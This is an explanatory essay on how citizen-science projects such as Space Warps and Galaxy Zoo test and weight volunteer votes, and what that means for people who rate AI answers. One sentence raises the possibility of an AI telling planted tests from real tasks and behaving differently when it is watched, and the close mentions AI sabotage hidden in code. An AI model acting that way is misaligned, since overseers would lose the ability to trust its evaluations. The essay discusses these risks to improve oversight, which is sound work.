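Gold items can also be used to test volunteers without training them. In the Euclid grading project, Holloway and colleagues hid 1,360 simulated lenses among the real candidates and gave no feedback on them. Volunteers found lenses with strong signals whatever the size of the arc, but missed more of them as the signal weakened. Professional researchers showed much the same pattern. Astronomers can use results like these to estimate what sorts of lens are missing from their catalogue, which they could not do with a single pass rate.

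The main Euclid search, which combined software, volunteers and researchers, still missed faint lenses. Holloway and colleagues estimate that it found 73% of definite lenses but only 34% of definite and probable lenses together.

### Planted questions for AI raters

The simplest gold item in AI rating is an instruction such as "Please select the first option", which anyone who reads it will get right. Subtler checks use ordinary-looking material with an obvious answer. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study in which people rated AI-generated images for harm, included five harmless examples that raters were supposed to mark "Not at all harmful". Someone who gave that answer to everything would pass all five, so the researchers also flagged people who chose it unusually often and reviewed their work by hand. They allowed for reasonable mistakes, such as when a rater chose "unsure" or explained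 an answer in a comment.

Such checks catch careless raters, but they don't test whether a careful rater can recognise a harmful image, just as a dud doesn't test whether a volunteer would recognise a lens.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested two kinds of planted question on 90 paid raters who were choosing between pairs of AI answers. Some raters got explicit instructions to pick a particular option. Others got questions disguised as ordinary pairs, in which one answer was clearly better. The researchers then compared accuracy on the remaining pairs between raters who passed every planted question and raters who failed at least one. The disguised questions separated good raters from poor ones more sharply.

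The researchers found the clear pairs by taking those on which a reward model was most certain. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's choices matched those of human raters on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. This method produces gold items with little effort, and experts can check the selection. But it favours easy questions, much as Space Warps did when it removed its faint lenses. And if the reward model has learned a mistake from earlier raters, such as a preference for confident answers, a rater who did not share that mistake could fail the test.

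Paying raters creates a further problem. Suppose a company gives a bonus to raters who do well enough on n gold questions. If each rater's effort were fixed, adding questions would very quickly make the pass-or-fail result reliable. But a rater who knows about the bonus can reduce their effort until the work is only just good enough to pass. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the variance of the result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. They recommend using between a few dozen and a hundred gold questions, partly because raters can learn to recognise a small set. Space Warps probably has fewer volunteers who reduce their effort in this way, because they are unpaid.

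Developers can also plant errors in the AI's work. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI did this to train and test CriticGPT, the AI critic of computer code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as a reviewer would, which gave the team an answer key. The team also tested the critic on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. OpenAI acknowledged that its method concentrated on errors that a reviewer can point to in one place, whereas real mistakes may run through many parts of an answer. Planted errors in work for human raters would have the same limitation, since a rater who catches every altered date in a report may still miss that the report leaves out the main evidence against its conclusion.

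### Who can write the answers?

Planting an error requires less knowledge than checking a whole piece of work. The Space Warps team knew where it had added an arc to a tile without having to know everything else in the tile. Similarly, a programmer can insert a bug into software too long for anyone to verify, then see how many raters find it.

False alarms are harder to score. If a rater objects to a part of the program where no error was planted, the rater may be wrong or may have found a real bug that nobody knew about. Planet Hunters has the same problem with unexplained dips. The problem gets worse as the work gets harder, because experts can certify fewer examples as free of errors. A developer could learn roughly how many planted errors its raters catch but still know little about how often they reject good work.

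Experts who plant errors also have to imagine them. If they can't follow an AI's reasoning, they may not know what its mistakes look like, and would tend to plant the kinds that people make. And if an AI can distinguish a planted test from a real task, its behaviour on the test may reveal little about its behaviour in ordinary use.

When nobody knows the true answer, a project can use expert opinion as its answer key. The Euclid grading project took its gold grades from about 50 researchers. The official answer for one training image was "possible lens", although only half of the researchers' grades agreed. Holloway and colleagues stress that such grades are subjective and that researchers often disagree. A volunteer's score therefore measures agreement with the researchers, and a volunteer who correctly saw more than the researchers did would lose marks.

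Astronomers expect to have a better way to test volunteers soon. A planned survey will measure the distances of 10,000 lenses from their light, confirming a large share of the Euclid candidates, and projects could then score both volunteers and researchers against the results. Some AI work can also be checked later, when an experiment succeeds or a forecast comes true, but overseers may never learn whether advice was good if nobody follows up on its effects.

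## How are the votes of unequal volunteers combined?

A plain vote fraction gives a careless newcomer's vote the same weight as that of someone who has spotted hundreds of simulated lenses. Space Warps instead uses each volunteer's estimated skill to calculate how far their vote should move the probability that an image contains a lens.

### The Space Warps rule

The calculation uses two numbers for each volunteer: c, the share of lenses they catch, and f, the share of lens-free images they wrongly flag. Both come from the gold-item formula given earlier, (1 + k) / (2 + n). Someone who has caught eight of nine simulated lenses has a c of 82%. If they also flagged none of the nine duds they saw, their score on duds is 10/11, so f is 1/11, or 9%.

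Let p be the current probability that an image contains a lens. If the volunteer marks a lens, Bayes' theorem (the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives) gives

new p = cp / (cp + f(1 − p)).

This is the formula for purity with p in place of the base rate. If the volunteer marks nothing,

new p = (1 − c)p / ((1 − c)p + (1 − f)(1 − p)).

The arithmetic is easier with odds, which are p / (1 − p). A "yes" multiplies the odds by c/f, and a "no" multiplies them by (1 − c)/(1 − f). For this volunteer, a "yes" multiplies the odds by nine and a "no" divides them by five. The next volunteer's vote then updates the new odds.

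The 1 and the 2 in the skill formula, known as add-one smoothing, prevent overconfidence. Without them, a volunteer with a perfect record on nine duds would have an f of zero, and a single "yes" from them would push the probability to 100%. Newcomers' first votes don't change the probability, because both their scores start at 0.5. Votes from people who click on every image change it little, because their c and f rise together. A volunteer who is reliably wrong is useful, as Marshall and colleagues point out, because the formula reverses the effect of their votes.

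Space Warps gave every image a starting probability of 2 in 10,000 of containing a lens, roughly the share of images the team expected to contain one. It counted an image as a candidate if its probability rose above 95% and rejected it if the probability fell below 1 in 10 million. If all volunteers are right 90% of the time, both on images with a lens and on images without one, each "yes" multiplies the odds of a lens by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If they are right 75% of the time, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 3.

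| "Yes" votes in a row | Probability of a lens, volunteers 90% right | Probability of a lens, volunteers 75% right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 57% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 92% | 4.6% |
| 6 | 99% | 13% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 92% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 97% |

The better volunteers need six straight "yes" votes to pass 0.95, and the weaker ones need eleven. Rejection takes four straight "no" votes from the better group and seven from the weaker. Rejection takes fewer votes because the starting odds must rise about 95,000-fold to reach the upper limit but fall only about 2,000-fold to reach the lower one. In practice, votes were mixed and skills varied, and an image typically needed about ten votes to reach either limit.

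The rule assumes that volunteers make their mistakes independently, which was not quite true even in Space Warps, where people could read a forum discussion of an image before voting on it. It also assumes that a volunteer is equally likely to catch every lens, however faint, and this can cause large errors. Suppose the volunteer with a c of 82% would catch only 20% of very faint arcs. Five "no" votes from such people on a faint arc should cut the odds roughly in half, but the rule divides them by more than 3,000. The first Space Warps search had removed the faintest arcs from its gold items, so its rule probably rejected real ones too readily.

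### Estimating skill without an answer key

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the raters' skill and the true answers together. They were working on medical records, in which several clinicians may give different answers about the same patient. For yes-or-no questions, the method runs as follows:

1. Take the vote fraction for each item as a provisional probability that it is a target.
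2. Estimate every rater's c and f as though those probabilities were the truth. An item with a probability of 0.9 counts as nine-tenths of a target and one-tenth of a non-target.
3. Recalculate each item's probability by Bayes' theorem, using the new values of c and f and the average probability as the base rate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

Suppose a rater has judged three items whose provisional probabilities of being targets are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and said "yes" only to the first. The three items count as 1.8 targets, of which the rater found 0.9, so c is 50%. They also count as 1.2 non-targets, of which the rater flagged 0.1, so f is about 8%.

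Dawid-Skene relies on raters being better than chance overall and making their mistakes independently. If so, raters who often agree with one another are probably right. But if most raters mistake the same lookalike for a target, the method labels it a target too. It then lowers the scores of the few who were right, so their votes count for less in the next round.

Volunteers' skill is also harder to measure when targets are rare. The average Space Warps volunteer would probably never see a real lens, so votes on real tiles could show how often that person raised false alarms but almost nothing about how many lenses they would catch. The project used simulated lenses to measure that.

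Marshall and colleagues also tried a joint estimate of this general type, solving for about 74,000 volunteer scores and 430,000 image probabilities at once. Their nightly calculation weighed each vote using only the volunteer's record at the time, so early votes counted for little even if the person later proved skilled. The joint estimate applied one fixed skill level to a volunteer's whole history. The two methods gave similar results in the first round of the search. In the second, the joint estimate seemed slightly better, but that test had only 152 simulated lenses, too few to be sure.

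A simpler approach scores volunteers by how often they side with the majority. *The SATCHEL pipeline* (Safron, Boyajian and Eisner, 2022) used it on 1.25 million classifications from an earlier version of Planet Hunters. The software set each volunteer's weight in proportion to the average support for the answers they had chosen. It then recalculated the support using the new weights and repeated both steps until the weights settled, which took 24 rounds.

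Majority agreement needs no gold items, but it assumes that the crowd is usually right. It can also reward people who make no effort. If 1% of items are targets, someone who always says "no" will agree with a competent majority about 99% of the time.

The Andromeda Project asked volunteers to find star clusters in Hubble images of the Andromeda galaxy. It avoided this problem by giving each volunteer two weights, one for "yes" votes and one for "no" votes (Johnson, Seth and colleagues, 2015, *PHAT Stellar Cluster Survey. II. Andromeda Project Cluster Catalog*). A volunteer's "yes" votes counted for more if other people had tended to mark the same objects. Their "no" votes counted for more if they had found most of the clusters that the crowd agreed on. Someone who circled nearly everything therefore had weak "yes" votes but strong "no" votes, which makes sense because an object that such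 a person passes over probably isn't a cluster.

### Evidence that weighting helps

Space Warps reports the largest gain. Marshall and colleagues reran their analysis with every volunteer fixed at 75% on both scores, which made all votes equal. Equal votes recovered less than 80% of the simulated lenses in the first round and less than 60% in the harder second round, however low the threshold for accepting a lens. Learned weights recovered about 90% in both rounds. The starting score made little difference as long as the software could keep learning. The researchers measured the gain on the same gold items that had set the weights, so the gain on real lenses may have been smaller.

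Weighting helped less in the Andromeda Project. The team compared the volunteers' catalogue with one that eight astronomers had made for part of the same area. At a completeness of 88.1%, weighting cut the share of doubtful objects from 15.2% to 9.8%. With that share held at 9.8%, it raised completeness from 84.6% to 88.1%. Some of the "doubtful" objects may have been real clusters that the astronomers had overlooked. The team also chose its weighting formula by testing many settings against the astronomers' catalogue, which probably made the improvement look a little larger than it was.

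A follow-up search of the Triangulum galaxy used the same kind of weights and again reduced contamination, according to Johnson, Wainer and colleagues (2022) in *The Panchromatic Hubble Andromeda Treasury*. The final catalogue included 90.5% of the clusters that the team's experts rated as good, with contamination of 4.4%. But the team also used a stricter standard for accepting a cluster, so those figures aren't due to weighting alone.

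Weighting votes can reduce the number needed as well as improve answers. *Integrating Human and Machine Intelligence in Galaxy Morphology Classification Tasks* (Beck, Scarlata and colleagues, 2018) applied the Space Warps rule to old votes from Galaxy Zoo 2, using only the opening question, which asked whether a galaxy was smooth or had visible features. The original project had collected a median of 44 votes per galaxy. The researchers had experts label about 3,500 galaxies to serve as gold items, then replayed the votes and stopped counting them for each galaxy once its probability crossed a limit.

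This method, which weighted volunteers' answers and stopped early on easy galaxies, classified galaxies nearly five times as fast, and 95.7% of its labels matched the original majority verdicts. Because those verdicts were the standard of comparison, the test could not measure whether the weighted answers were closer to the truth. It also did not separate the effect of weighting from that of stopping early.

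### When weighting makes little difference

In *The impact of human expert visual inspection* (Rojas, Collett and colleagues, 2023), 55 people, most of them lensing researchers, graded possible lenses. The team weighted each person's grades by how often that person had been correct on images with known answers. The weighted and unweighted scores were so similar that the team went back to plain averages. They explained the similarity by saying that most participants performed similarly.

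Weighting votes can help when some raters are more accurate than others. Suppose three people judge an item that is equally likely to be a target or not, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote is right 78% of the time, and weighting cannot improve it because the votes deserve equal weight. Now suppose one person is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, so the average is still 70%. The majority is right 79% of the time, but the Space Warps rule would always give the best rater's answer and be right 90% of the time.

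The number of votes also affects how much weighting helps. The lens graders supplied about 45 grades per image, and the Andromeda Project collected at least 80 votes per image. With that many, individual quirks largely average out even without weighting. Johnson and colleagues expected weighting to be much more valuable in projects that could not collect so many votes. This fits the results from Space Warps, where about ten votes usually had to settle an image and a run of unskilled volunteers could cause a lens to be missed.

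How a project measures volunteers' skill may make little difference. Safron and colleagues ran their Planet Hunters analysis with volunteers weighted by their performance on simulated planets, by their agreement with the majority, and by both. The simulation weights recovered slightly more simulated planets and the agreement weights slightly more real planet candidates, but the differences were well within the margin of error. The team didn't compare these results with an unweighted vote, so the test can't show how much any of the weights helped.

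They still had a practical reason to include majority agreement. About 54% of their volunteers, who made 23% of the classifications, had never seen a simulation, so gold items alone would have given the project no information about them.

### How gold items can mislead

The Andromeda team had planted more than 3,000 synthetic clusters but decided not to use them to weight volunteers' votes. Johnson and colleagues gave two reasons. Most votes were on real images, so relying on the synthetic clusters would have left out most of the evidence about each person and made the scores noisier. They also thought that weighting tends to produce a catalogue that resembles whatever the project used to calibrate it. Their synthetic clusters were deliberately close to the limit of what people could see, so volunteers who did well on them might not have been the best judges of ordinary clusters.

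Another reason the Triangulum team did not use synthetic clusters to weight volunteers' votes is that it needed them to measure how many clusters the search had missed. If it had also used them to set the weights, the weighted crowd would have looked better at finding synthetic clusters than real ones.

The gold items in Active Asteroids cover only one kind of answer. The project asks whether an asteroid has a comet-like tail or cloud around it, and all its training images show one. A volunteer who says "yes" to everything therefore gets a perfect training score, as *The Active Asteroids Citizen Science Program* (Chandler, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) explains. This was a real risk, because about 35% of users said "yes" more than 20% of the time, while the team thought that no more than about 1% of the images deserved a "yes".

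The team weighted each volunteer's vote by combining training accuracy, the number of images classified, and a penalty for saying "yes" often. It then adjusted the threshold for each weighting scheme so that the candidates still included every image on a list of strong cases the team had checked. Equal votes produced 2,513 candidates from about 170,000 images, and the combined weights produced 1,718, so the experts had about a third fewer images to inspect.

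Training accuracy alone shortened the list to 1,807, which is most of the improvement, so even a flawed measure of skill can be useful. But the team chose the mixture that gave the shortest list on these same images, so the small extra gain from the other two measures might not carry over to new images. The Space Warps rule would have dealt with the habitual "yes" voters directly, but it would have needed training images of inactive asteroids to estimate their false-alarm rates.

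### A few people do most of the work

In Space Warps, 375 people, or 1% of the volunteers, made 90% of the contribution to the first round. Marshall and colleagues measured contribution by crediting each vote with the information it would be expected to give about an image with a 50% chance of containing a lens. The scale runs from 0 for a guess to 1 for a vote from someone who is never wrong. A vote from someone who is right 90% of the time is worth 0.53, and a vote from someone who is right 75% of the time is worth 0.19. The average volunteer scored 0.04, equivalent to being right about 62% of the time, partly because so many people left before the software could estimate their accuracy.

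Simple counts of work are less extreme but still very uneven. In the Andromeda Project, 543 of 29,262 participants made half the classifications, while the median participant looked at three images. In the Triangulum search, 50 of 2,757 people did half the work. *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications* (Sauermann and Franzoni) covers the first 180 days of seven Zooniverse projects that started in 2010. On average, the busiest 10% of a project's users supplied 79% of its classifications, with a range of 71% to 88%, and only 27% of users came back for a second day.

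The imbalance in how much volunteers contribute makes weighting easier. A project has plenty of evidence about the people who cast most of the votes, and it loses little by treating the rest as average. The Andromeda team gave standard weights to anyone who had classified fewer than 50 images, but could still weight about 90% of all classifications individually.

The drawback is that the effective crowd is much smaller than the number of volunteers. By Marshall and colleagues' measure, nearly 37,000 Space Warps volunteers had the combined skill of about 1,470 people who never made a mistake. Relying on a few strong voters also means that their errors do more damage. In one case, the estimated probability that an image contained a lens had fluctuated over 20 votes, then rose sharply when a single highly rated volunteer marked a lens that wasn't there. The team thought such failures were rare.

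Almost all of the most active volunteers were skilled, but Marshall and colleagues estimated that a few thousand other people could have contributed as much if they had classified more images. A project that wants more good judges may therefore do better to persuade existing volunteers to return than to recruit new ones.

### Weighting the people who rate AI answers

OpenAssistant, Arena and the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues all counted raters equally. Adding a measure of reliability is not technically difficult. Xi Chen, Paul Bennett and colleagues showed how in 2013 with a method called Crowd-BT, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula. If q is the chance that a perfectly reliable rater would prefer answer A, then the chance that a particular rater picks A is

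hq + (1 − h)(1 − q),

where h is that rater's reliability. At h = 1 the rater follows the ordinary formula, at 0.5 the choice is a coin toss, and at 0 it is reversed. The software estimates the quality scores and every rater's h together, much as Dawid-Skene does for labels.

*am-ELO* (2025) applies a similar idea to public rankings of AI models. It multiplies the gap between two models' scores by a number that represents the voter's ability. When the gap is one point, a voter with an ability of 0 picks the stronger model 50% of the time, rising to 73% for an ability of 1 and 88% for an ability of 2. The ranking then depends more on voters whose choices fit a consistent order of models.

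Both methods are more elaborate versions of majority agreement. They can detect people who vote at random or try to promote one model. But, like majority agreement, they would also mark down an expert who keeps noticing errors that other voters miss. Testing whether the weighted model predicts new votes better would not reveal this problem, because most of the new votes would contain the same mistake.

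Reliability weights have a similar effect on a reward model. Suppose the model scores answer A five points above answer B, and a rater chooses B. The usual training penalty is about 5. If the rater's h is 0.8, the Crowd-BT formula reduces the penalty to about 1.6, and a larger gap would barely raise it. This protects the model from careless clicks, but it also weakens the correction when the model is confidently wrong and the rater is right, which is when a developer most needs the rater's judgment.

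The amount of evidence about each rater varies widely. Arena's early voters cast fewer than three votes each on average, so no method could have measured the skill of a typical voter. The 143 raters in Anthropic's public dataset each supplied far more, but each rated only the answers from their own conversations, so no pair of answers has a second opinion. A developer would have to assess each rater by comparing their choices with those of a reward model trained on everyone's choices, or by planting gold items, which have known correct answers.

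The golden questions that Liu and colleagues tested in 2025 are a cruder form of weighting: a company keeps the raters who pass and drops those who fail. Volunteer projects suggest two precautions. First, the golden questions should not all reward the same habit. If the longer answer is always correct, a rater who always picks the longer answer will look like an expert. Second, the developer should keep some golden questions out of the weighting, as the Triangulum team did with its synthetic clusters, to find out what the weighted raters still miss.

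Weights may also go out of date. Chen, Zheng and Zhu argued in 2026 that Arena's voters have grown pickier, but most of these methods treat each rater's skill as fixed. Active Asteroids updated volunteers' weights as they classified more images, and some people's weights fell. A developer could do the same with raters who work for months, as long as it kept testing them.

Weighting votes could probably help most where a few raters of very different skill judge each answer. OpenAssistant, with three rankings per set of replies, was closer to that situation than the Andromeda Project, with its 80 votes per image. Weighting would probably help less in the fact-checking experiment. Raters' errors there seemed to be correlated, so the best raters may have made the same mistakes as everyone else.

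Weighting votes would also concentrate influence even further among a few raters. If a developer kept only the most reliable third of a group of 143 raters, 48 people would determine which outputs the reward model scored highly. That may be worthwhile for questions of fact, but it is harder to justify for questions of taste or values.

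## When do more people stop helping?

Most rules for combining votes assume that raters make their mistakes independently. So does the classic argument for large groups, which the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, made in 1785. He considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers. If each member is right more than half the time, independently of the others, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

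Even weak judges do well as a group under these conditions. If everyone is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 people is right about 84% of the time and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%. The theorem also implies that adding people makes the majority less accurate when each person is right less than half the time. If everyone is right 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time.

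Secret votes can still be correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, assumptions or working conditions. For example, a blurred image affects everyone who looks at it. Rare targets have a similar effect, because people tend to miss a larger share of them.

A newer version of the theorem allows for misleading questions, on which most people are more likely to be wrong than right. A very large crowd gets these wrong almost every time, and adding more people doesn't help.

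This could explain why voting helped so little in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues. Suppose 81% of the sentences were straightforward, and each rater had a 90% chance of judging them correctly, while the other 19% were misleading, and each rater had only a 10% chance. Individuals would be right about 75% of the time and majorities of five about 80%, close to the experiment's results. A majority of a thousand raters would still be right only 81% of the time. Other mixtures would also fit the results, so this is only a possible explanation.

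### The effective number of raters

Let r be the correlation between two raters' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. If r is the same for every pair, n raters are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent raters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 book *Survey Sampling*.

To derive the formula, we score each mistake as 1 and each correct answer as 0, and write v for the variance of one rater's score. The average score of n independent raters has variance v/n. Correlation raises this to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because each rater's errors overlap with those of the other n − 1. The formula gives the number of independent raters whose average would have the same variance.

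| Raters | Worth at r = 0.01 | Worth at r = 0.1 | Worth at r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 28.8 | 8.2 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/r. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at r = 0.1, even a thousand people have an effective number of only about ten. The formula describes how much the crowd's vote share would vary, so it doesn't directly give the majority's chance of being right.

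Shared errors also make unanimous votes less trustworthy. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong together about once in 20 million questions. With moderately correlated errors, this happened about once in 2,000, and with strongly correlated errors, about once in 66.

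### Galaxies in a mirror

The original Galaxy Zoo asked volunteers whether each spiral galaxy turned clockwise or anticlockwise. Astronomers expect the two directions to be equally common, because the universe should have no preferred direction. In the 2008 paper *Galaxy Zoo*, Kate Land and colleagues counted the galaxies on which more than 80% of votes agreed. They found 18,471 anticlockwise spirals and 17,100 clockwise. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a billion tries.

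To find out whether the anticlockwise excess was real or came from the volunteers, the team put 91,303 galaxies back on the website, both as black-and-white copies and as mirror images. If anticlockwise galaxies were more common, the mirror images should have shown a clockwise excess. But volunteers still favoured anticlockwise, which received 6.0% of votes on the unmirrored copies and 5.9% on the mirrored ones, compared with 5.5% and 5.6% for clockwise. The rest of the votes went to other categories. In a roughly random sample, 739 clockwise and 739 anticlockwise galaxies passed the 80% test both before and after mirroring.

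The excess therefore came from the classification process. Land and colleagues couldn't tell whether people see anticlockwise spirals more easily or whether something about the website, such as the position of its buttons, influenced their choices. Users in general clicked "anticlockwise" more often, so a few careless or malicious users didn't cause the excess.

Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016), in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding*, found that volunteers almost never disagreed about a galaxy's direction. The bias towards anticlockwise galaxies arose when volunteers were unsure whether a galaxy had visible spiral arms, because they were slightly more likely to call it a spiral if it turned anticlockwise. Selecting spirals by the volunteers' votes gave 25,625 anticlockwise galaxies and 24,572 clockwise ones. When a computer program selected the spirals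 instead, using only information that did not reveal their direction, the volunteers' votes gave 19,829 anticlockwise and 19,743 clockwise, a difference easily explained by chance.

The bias was small, with anticlockwise galaxies making up 51.9% of the original count instead of 50%. In a sample a tenth of the size, the excess would have been weak evidence. Having so many volunteers reduced the random error so much that a slight bias they shared looked like a real property of the universe.

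### When extra votes do help

Independent errors do average out. In Beta Catchers, volunteers mark Alzheimer's-related lesions on images of brain tissue. Michelucci, Onac and colleagues, in *Embedding human judgment in crowd aggregation*, measured how much accuracy varied between groups of the same size, for sizes from 3 to 26 volunteers. The variation was almost exactly inversely proportional to the square root of group size, as expected if errors are independent. Groups of 20 therefore varied about half as much as groups of five.

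The researchers trace much of this noise to the software that merges the volunteers' marks. It uses only the distance between marks, so it can combine two lesions or split one. The team proposes asking people about the doubtful pairs of marks. But their test could not rule out a shared bias. If all the volunteers overlooked the same faint lesions, every group would score lower, and the variation between groups could still shrink as the groups grew.

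In a project on wetland loss in Louisiana, the value of extra votes depended on the image. Volunteers searched aerial photographs for signs of damage, such as shoreline erosion, or of restoration. Gandhi, Spatharioti and colleagues, in *Performance of Paid and Volunteer Image Labeling in Citizen Science*, found that accuracy rose little after the first five to ten votes. Going from three votes to ten added about ten percentage points on images where 66% to 83% of volunteers agreed. The extra votes made little difference on easier images, where volunteers were already right, or on harder ones, where they were nearly evenly split.

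### Paid and volunteer raters

The wetland project also hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The majority vote of paid workers matched the experts on 70.4% of images, compared with 89.6% for volunteers. Answering "no" every time would have matched them on 67.1%. The volunteers supplied far more votes per image, but their accuracy was still 86.5% when the researchers used equal numbers of votes.

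The payment scheme may explain part of the gap. Each worker received $1.30 however many images they labelled, so they had little financial reason to take care. The two groups also worked at different times, and the researchers compared them after the project had finished, without randomly assigning people to conditions.

In a second set of photographs, experts reviewed only the images on which the two crowds disagreed, and agreed with the volunteers 74.6% of the time. But "no" was the right answer for 75.9% of those images, so the volunteers may have done well mainly because they said "no" more often.

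Gandhi and colleagues also tried Dawid-Skene, which estimates raters' skill from their agreement with one another. It raised the paid workers' accuracy by 12.5 points on the first set of photographs but lowered it by 2.7 on the second. It lowered the volunteers' accuracy on both sets, by 6.7 and 10.4 points. The researchers did not determine why accuracy fell, but shared errors are one possibility.

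Earlier studies that Gandhi and colleagues review suggest that the gap between paid workers and volunteers depends on the task. The two groups did similarly well on simple tasks, while volunteers did better on some harder ones.

Volunteers can also judge text, a task closer to rating AI answers. In *Lessons Learned from a Citizen Science Project for Natural Language Processing*, Klie, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked people whether statements supported or opposed a claim, repeating part of a task paid workers had done. Volunteers from mailing lists and university courses produced high-quality labels. But the project attracted only 98 people, who covered about 8% of the original dataset in two months. An AI developer that needs hundreds of thousands of ratings would find it hard to rely on volunteers unless the task were unusually appealing.

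### Length, formatting and tone

People who vote on AI answers tend to favour longer ones. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Voters may have been responding partly to quality, since the three lowest-rated models often gave short answers.

LMSYS (2024) announced an adjustment that August to separate style from substance in Chatbot Arena's scores. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how it works. They add a style term to the Bradley–Terry formula, so the chance that a voter prefers model A's answer to model B's becomes

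1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + gz)),

where a and b are the models' scores, z is the difference in a style feature such as length, and g is how strongly voters respond to that feature. The software estimates g from the votes along with the scores. If A wins 60% of the time, the usual formula puts it 0.41 points ahead. If its longer answers account for 0.2 of those points, its adjusted lead is 0.21, equivalent to winning 55% of the time between answers of equal length.

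The adjustment accounted for length, headings, bold text and lists, and length had the largest effect. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, repeated the exercise with 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar website run by the French government. They estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%. The same increase in length raised the odds by 8.3%, and the same increase in vocabulary variety raised them by 16.8%.

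These effects are small for a single vote, but they don't cancel out when thousands of voters share them. Adjusting for style moved 36 of the 116 models by ten or more places in the ranking, but comparisons with outside tests of ability did not show that the adjusted ranking was better. A longer answer may be more complete, so removing the effect of length can also remove real differences in quality. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

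The length effect also varies between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined a dataset in which preferred answers were only about three words longer on average.

Voters also respond to tone. In Arena's *sentiment control*, an AI model labelled the tone of each answer, and very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. This result is about warmth, and there is less evidence about confidence. *compar:IA* (2026) lists a confident tone as a likely source of bias among its voters but does not measure the effect.

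### Raters who ask the same chatbot

A rater who is unsure about an answer can ask a chatbot. If many raters do this, they may all receive the same wrong advice, even if they use different products.

Kohli gave nine chatbots from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single chatbot at 71.8%.

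Across three similar datasets, ten human judgments were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. By the same formula, that implies an r of about 0.08 to 0.16, so even an unlimited crowd would be worth only about 6 to 12 independent people. But the judgments were scored against the majority verdict of 100 people, so a mistake that most people made would have counted as correct. Human errors may therefore be more alike than these figures suggest.

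*Bridging Dependence* (2026) analyses how much copying a majority can tolerate when each person either follows an "opinion leader" or judges alone. Suppose raters working alone are right 75% of the time. If 34 out of 100 copy a chatbot's wrong answer, the other 66 will cast an average of 49.5 correct votes, just short of a majority. In a large crowd, the majority would be wrong whenever the chatbot was wrong and more than a third of raters copied it.

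Chatbots can also strengthen biases that raters already have. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with human judges on 419 pairs of answers. In 248 of those cases (59%), it chose a longer answer than the judges did.

Kohli tested chatbots without raters, so the results show how similar the chatbots' advice is likely to be, but not how many raters follow it. Raters who use a chatbot to find sources and then read them may also stay more independent than raters who copy its verdict.

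### Making errors less alike

A developer can estimate r by giving several raters the same gold items and comparing their mistakes. Kohli's estimates became stable after about 200 items.

Mirroring works when a change to an item should have a predictable effect on the answer. For example, swapping the positions of two AI answers should not change which one people prefer. Compar:IA's voters passed this kind of check, choosing the answer labelled "A" 49.9% of the time. To test for a formatting bias, a developer could show some raters an answer with bold text and others the same answer without it. Li and colleagues hoped to run randomised trials like this because their adjustment can't show whether style caused the votes. Rewording the question barely changed the effective number of Kohli's chatbots, which stayed at about 2.2.

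Statistical correction works best when researchers have independent evidence of what the result should be. After the mirror test had shown that the galaxies were balanced, Land and colleagues lowered the threshold for clockwise spirals from 80% to 78%, which gave 18,467 clockwise galaxies and 18,471 anticlockwise ones. They called the correction crude because the bias might vary with a galaxy's brightness or distance. Arena has no such benchmark, because nobody knows how often the longer answer should win.

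Making a crowd of raters more varied can help more than making it larger. At r = 0.1, doubling the crowd from 100 to 200 people raises its effective number only from 9.2 to 9.6. Halving r to 0.05 with 100 people raises it to 16.8.

It is less clear how to find raters whose errors differ. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges. Their errors correlated at 0.53 between judges built on related models and 0.34 between the rest, so adding an unrelated model helped more than writing a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and each of the three most similar pairs consisted of chatbots from different companies. A developer that recruits people from different countries or professions should likewise check whether their errors differ, especially if those people are free to consult the same chatbots.

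## Do crowds catch rare events?

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This low-prevalence effect can affect everyone doing a search, so adding raters may not cancel it. The serious failures that AI developers most want raters to catch, such as dangerous medical advice or sabotage hidden in a program, appear in very few answers.
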